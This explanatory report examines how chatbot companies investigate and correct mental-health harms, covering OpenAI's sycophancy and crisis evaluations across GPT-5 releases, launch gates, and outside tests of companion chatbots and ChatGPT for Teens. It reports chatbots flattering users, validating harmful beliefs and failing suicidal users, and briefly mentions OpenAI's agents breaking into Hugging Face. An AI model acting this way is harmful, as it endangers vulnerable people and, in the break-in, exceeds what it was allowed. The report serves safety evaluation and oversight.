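Without public reports from companies, researchers rely on databases of news stories, which are hard to turn into a count of deaths. The OECD's monitor had 77 American entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the framework study removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database's 12 matching entries for 2025 yielded an estimate of between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of them described problems across whole platforms. Those two entries account for almost all of the increase from the 2024 estimate of two conversations.

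The researchers therefore tried another method. They combined OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, and with the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests. They estimated that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2.4 million of 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations rose by two thirds, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Each conversation had therefore probably become safer, although chatbots would seem more dangerous to anyone who looked only at the number.

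Both totals are probably too high. OpenAI measured undesired replies in conversations it chose for their difficulty, and ordinary conversations should have fewer. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. These errors matter less for the trend if they stayed about the same in both years. Even so, the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while the harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data were too uncertain to classify the trend.

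Counting incidents better would still not reveal their causes, because the databases lack the companies' records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database recorded the technical cause as "distributional bias." With the company's records, an investigator could have checked whether the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's replies had produced the bias. Likewise, a news story about a death linked to a chatbot may quote the worst reply, but it cannot show which model version wrote it, what the memory feature had added, or whether the conversation had been flagged and was awaiting review.

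## Whether findings change training and evaluations

In the invented case, the company might establish that a saved note and a new model version together led its chatbot to encourage a sleepless man to drive. Knowing this doesn't make other sleepless users safer until the company takes a *corrective action*, a change made in response to an investigation's findings.

### From a finding to a launch gate

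The company can carry the finding through six steps:

1. Describe the failure in general terms. Here, the chatbot treats signs of mania as good news and helps the user act on them.
2. Write a family of test conversations that share the failure but differ in their details, such as one with a student who wants to spend her savings after three nights awake.
3. Turn the conversations into an evaluation by fixing the rules for scoring replies, and confirm that the faulty model fails it.
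4. Make the evaluation a *launch gate*, which a model must pass before release, and set the pass mark before seeing any scores.
5. Change the training until a new model passes.
6. After release, check real conversations for the same failure.

If a company does not require each new model to pass a test for the fault before release, it may fix one model and reintroduce the fault in the next. It also will not know whether its tests resembled real conversations unless it checks after release.

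Researchers can turn one case into many tests. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what followed. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, which made 120 scenarios per case and 2,160 in all. In one case, a man who believed that his chatbot was sentient and that a company had killed it became violent. In one variation, the chatbot still reinforced the user's beliefs, but the user was a teenager arguing with his family about screen time.

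The researchers ran the scenarios on four models without system prompts and used GPT-5-mini to classify whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It classified 37% of the replies as making harm more likely. GPT-5 did best, with 87% of its replies making harm less likely, compared with 26% for a model popular for role-play. GPT-5's replies helped less often when the signs were subtle, 76% of the time at the earliest stage of a crisis compared with 93% at the fourth. A company that tests only explicit emergencies would therefore miss many of its model's failures.

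Every scenario led towards a crisis, and half of the models did much worse than the others, so the 37% figure should not be read as an estimate for real use. GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages and a smaller related model judged the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5. The judging model was given each scenario's intended ending but not the earlier messages, so it might have marked down a reply for omitting a crisis line that the chatbot had just given. A company could avoid some of these problems by starting from its own activity logs and having clinicians check a sample of the scores.

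### Weak and strong remedies

The US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks corrective actions as weak, intermediate or strong, according to how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The National Patient Safety Foundation included the ranking in its 2015 guide to root cause analysis and recommended at least one intermediate or strong action after each investigation. The protocol, training programme and poster that followed the first wrong-lens operation all rank as weak.

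The ranking was written for hospitals, but chatbot remedies fit it fairly well.

| Strength | In a hospital | In a chatbot service |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reminders, warnings, new policies, staff training | Break reminders, a crisis line added to a reply, a new written rule |
| Intermediate | Checklists, better software, more staff | Post-training, notes that carry warning signs between chats, more reviewers |
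| Strong | Redesign that makes the error impossible or very hard | Withdrawing a faulty model, removing a dangerous feature, blocking a reply before the user sees it |

Staff training is a weak safeguard because a nurse can forget what a course taught. Post-training a model is stronger because it changes the weights behind every reply, but it only makes bad replies less likely. Blocking replies is a strong safeguard only if the classifier recognises the danger, and OpenAI has found that its classifiers sometimes rate dangerous content as less severe than it is. A launch gate is strong if a failing score automatically stops the release, but it works more like a checklist if managers can overrule it.

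### What OpenAI changed in 2025

After withdrawing its sycophantic April 2025 update, OpenAI promised in May to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. This policy would have stopped the April update had it been in place.

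Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept the promise. When it released GPT-5 in August, OpenAI reported "significant advances" in minimizing sycophancy. But its later safety reports on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant do not list a sycophancy score. The company may still run the test without publishing the result.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies less often than GPT-4o, by more than 25%. OpenAI didn't give GPT-4o's rate, so the drop could have been roughly from 4% to 3% or from 40% to 30%. In the same post, OpenAI promised an update after which the model would recommend rest to a user who hasn't slept and thinks he can drive around the clock.

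In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls within a month. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model for each message and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Switching can help only if the system recognises that a message is sensitive.

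The promised GPT-5 update went live on 3 October. Its results depend a good deal on who measured them.

| Area | Acceptable replies in hard tests, August and October versions of GPT-5, scored by software | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Replies that fell short in real use, OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27%, then 92% | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
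| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50%, then 97% | 42% fewer | 80% fewer |

In the first row, the share of replies the software judged unacceptable fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians compared against the older GPT-4o, so they should have found the larger improvement if GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in August. The conversations and the standards differed, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI also uses its guides to good and bad replies both to train the model and to track its performance, so the software may give high scores to habits the model learned in training.

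The 27% figure probably also understates how well the August model performed in general. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so an old model was bound to score poorly on them. The clinicians' figures may be the best guide to the size of the improvement, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and they also judged hard cases.

OpenAI then added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. Within about two months of describing the danger in August, the company had taken nearly every step towards requiring models to pass a test for it before launch. It did not announce a pass mark.

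### Lower scores in later models

OpenAI's next release came 16 days after that announcement, despite lower scores on two tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. Its failure rate therefore roughly doubled on the first test and quadrupled on the second.

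The company had some grounds for doing so. The new model still did much better than the August one, and the tests used unusually hard conversations. In a small trial with real users, its replies seemed slightly better than the October model's on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both results. But in May OpenAI had promised to give other warnings more weight when such trials looked good, and the tests it had just added to its launch process had produced such a warning. Evidently, OpenAI did not require a new model to match its predecessor on those tests before launch.

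The published scores may still have influenced training. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5% on mental health. It also said the new models had improved on the tests where GPT-5.1 had been weaker, although the Instant version's score on emotional reliance fell slightly, to 93.8%.

Scores from different reports are hard to compare. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 68.8% in the GPT-5.1 report two weeks later. The model was the same, so the test or its scoring must have changed. It is safer to judge long-term trends from a single report that tests several models together.

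OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a table showing the share of the chatbot's replies that followed its safety policies. By then, OpenAI had switched to testing with simulated users.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
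| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, and saw no increase in undesirable replies in its trials with real users. But the share of self-harm replies that broke the rules was 8.7%, up from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. A company that compares each model only with the one before it can release several models in a row that are each slightly worse than the last. A better release standard would also require a new model to match the best earlier one, within the margin of error.

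The newest tests more closely resemble the conversations in the best-known cases. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first evaluations specifically for users under 18. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described tests in which no single message reveals that the user may be in danger, but the conversation as a whole does. OpenAI reported that the new model improved on all of these tests. Such a test might have caught the reply to Luca Walker, who said his questions were for research.

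### Safety summaries

Better training cannot help a model recognise a warning sign that is missing from its input. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are meant to supply warning signs from earlier chats.

In tests of long single conversations, OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. The company gave no starting rates, but a rate can rise by 50% only if it starts at 67% or lower, so at least a third of the replies in the hard single-conversation tests for suicide and self-harm had been unsafe. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was 50% or lower.

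The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could affect a user's later chats. For example, a novelist might write about a suicidal character and then receive crisis advice when asking about something else. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that such mistakes are uncommon or don't annoy people much.

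The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they might not have helped the sleepless driver, who was elated and had no wish to hurt anyone.

### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic has published the closest equivalent to OpenAI's figures, also based on its own measurements. In its prefilling test on real conversations about suicide and other struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately much more often than the older Opus 4.1.

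Google, Meta and Character.AI do not appear to have published a comparable series of scores, so most of the evidence about them comes from outside tests. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025). It found that the companies had recently improved how their chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide, but that all four chatbots still missed other mental health conditions. In a separate assessment, the group reported that Meta AI's safety systems regularly failed teenagers in crisis and overlooked clear signs of self-harm.

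Character.AI went further than the other companies by barring minors from open-ended chats. The ban protects teenagers only if the age check works, and it does not change how the model behaves towards adults.

### Which changes followed from which deaths

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe safety testing as reactive. They point out that Character.AI added suicide prevention features after a lawsuit, and that OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy after reports of psychosis. The order of events makes it plausible that the lawsuit and the reports prompted these changes, but the companies may already have been working on them. Companies' own explanations seldom make clear what prompted a change.

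| Change | Reason the company gave | Link to a particular death |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophancy evaluations, May 2025 | The withdrawn GPT-4o update | None |
| OpenAI's plans for safer long conversations, August 2025 | Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Timing, and a mention of unnamed "heartbreaking cases" |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 update, October 2025 | A wider effort to improve replies to people in distress | Timing only |
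| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | The unpredictability of long conversations | Timing only |
| OpenAI's direct contacts with Canadian police, promised in February 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge shooting | Documented in OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government |
| OpenAI's safety summaries, May 2026 | Warning signs spread over several chats | Timing only |

OpenAI published its post in August 2025, the same month as the Raine family's lawsuit. The company wrote that it had already planned to describe its safety work after its next major update, and gave the "heartbreaking cases" as a reason for publishing early. The post is therefore evidence that the cases affected the timing of publication, but not that they changed what OpenAI was building.

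OpenAI has been much more explicit about what it changed after an incident in which nobody died. The GPT-6 Astra report says that after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the company introduced strict controls on training and evaluations to fix the weaknesses the break-in had exposed. It also describes new alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. No comparable document connects a change in a chatbot's training to an investigation of a named user's death.

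Lawsuits give companies a reason not to say which incidents led to which changes, and users benefit from a good fix whatever its origin. But if OpenAI does not disclose which failures a test represents, outsiders cannot check whether it covers the ones that mattered. A test based on Adam Raine's case, for instance, would need to check whether the chatbot discourages a teenager from showing his distress when he wants someone to notice it. A model could get much better at recommending helplines and still fail that test.

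### Companion chatbots and users in crisis

Independent tests can show whether improvements reach the products people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or steering the user away from other people.

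| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters scored within the margin of error of one another, although one was a bully and another a therapist. This suggests that their main problem comes from the model or settings they share, and that rewriting one character would not help much. Liao and colleagues could not separate the effects of training from those of system prompts or other parts of the product, so the company would have to test for the cause itself.

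A model can recognise a crisis and still reply harmfully, so a company that tests only whether its model notices distress could pass a dangerous one. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, but every conversation it had with a user who was planning suicide was marked harmful at least five times.

The exact rates are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their review did not test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most when companion users moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, and the researchers later revised the definitions. GPT-5.4 was also judging a product made by its own developer, OpenAI. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is small enough to be due to chance, but judging errors are much less likely to explain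 the gap between 10% and 92.5%.

GPT-5.5 received about 2.1 harmful marks per 20 replies, or roughly one in ten. OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.5 Instant found that 8.7% of its replies about self-harm broke the rules. The two tests used different standards, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but the outside result doesn't suggest that OpenAI's figure was far too low. About 89% of the conversations would have contained at least one harmful mark if the marks had fallen at random, but only 48% did, so the failures were concentrated in certain replies or conversations. An investigator should look for what those have in common.

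### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Bonifacic (2026) reported the rating on 8 October in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

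Psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of the mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. Some of ChatGPT's replies to these prompts got worse and others improved.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these resources or a general medical one | 77% | 74% |
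| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, such as whether the user was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards. The later replies were about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one.

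The rating reflects these missed referrals more than dangerous advice. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm, and its clinicians judged much of the content sound. The teen features may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The group did not measure how often its reviewers agreed.

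OpenAI disputed one finding in the assessment, that new accounts produced no parental alerts. It told the group that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. This weakens the evidence that OpenAI's systems failed to detect the danger, but a parent who has just linked an account would have no reason to expect the delay.

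OpenAI reported better scores on its under-18 tests while Common Sense Media was doing this outside testing. Both sets of results could be right even if they came from the same model, because OpenAI mainly asks whether a reply breaks a rule, while Common Sense Media asked whether the reply gave a teenager the help a psychiatrist would want. A kind reply with no hotline can pass the first test and fail the second. An evaluation based on an investigation should score both what the chatbot must avoid and what it should have done.

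When a tester posing as a teenager described hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose the better of two replies. The sycophancy problem reportedly arose because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on such choices. If OpenAI also trains on choices made in conversations like this one, people in the middle of a psychotic episode may be influencing how later models respond to psychosis.

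### Passing the known case and failing its variants

A company can train a model to handle the conversation that preceded a death without correcting the underlying fault. Suppose it trains the model on 500 conversations in which a sleepless user wants to drive. The model may learn to recommend rest whenever someone mentions both lost sleep and a car, but still praise a sleepless user who wants to give away his savings. If the company's tests are also about driving, the model might score 99% on them but only 60% on conversations about giving away savings.

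In November 2025, Common Sense Media found improvement in how chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide, but not in how they handled other conditions, which fits this pattern. Another possible explanation is that the other conditions are harder to recognise, since people seldom say that they are becoming manic.

The usual precaution is to keep some variants out of training. In the driver's case, the company could train on conversations about travel and money and test on ones about medicine and quitting a job. Different people, or a different model, should write the test conversations so that they don't share the training set's phrasing. OpenAI does something similar for attempts to trick its models into giving dangerous help. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, half of those attempts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. The company could likewise report separate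 scores for the kinds of crisis conversation that were in the training data and the kinds that were not.

Even hidden tests become less reliable if a company uses them to choose among many versions of a model, because the chosen version may have scored best partly by luck on those particular conversations. A final set of test conversations that the company uses only once, or that an outside group holds, would avoid this.

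### What zero failures can show

GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 100% on OpenAI's simulated mental health conversations. A perfect score is good news, but how good depends on the number of tests. If a model fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

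(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that passes all 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. Roughly 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them has one such conversation, the model could fail about 4,000 of them every week.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible | People affected among 1.35 million |
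|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 400 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Hard tests should produce more failures than ordinary conversations, which makes a perfect score on them more reassuring. But 1,000 variations on ten cases are not 1,000 independent tests, and perhaps none of them resembles the next conversation that goes wrong.

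A staged release can find failures that are too rare for the tests to catch. If OpenAI gave a new model to 1% of its users, about 13,500 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent would use it in the first week, and a failure rate of 0.3% would produce about 40 bad conversations. The company would have to find them among millions of harmless ones and act before extending the release. In the meantime, the other 99% of users would still have the old model.
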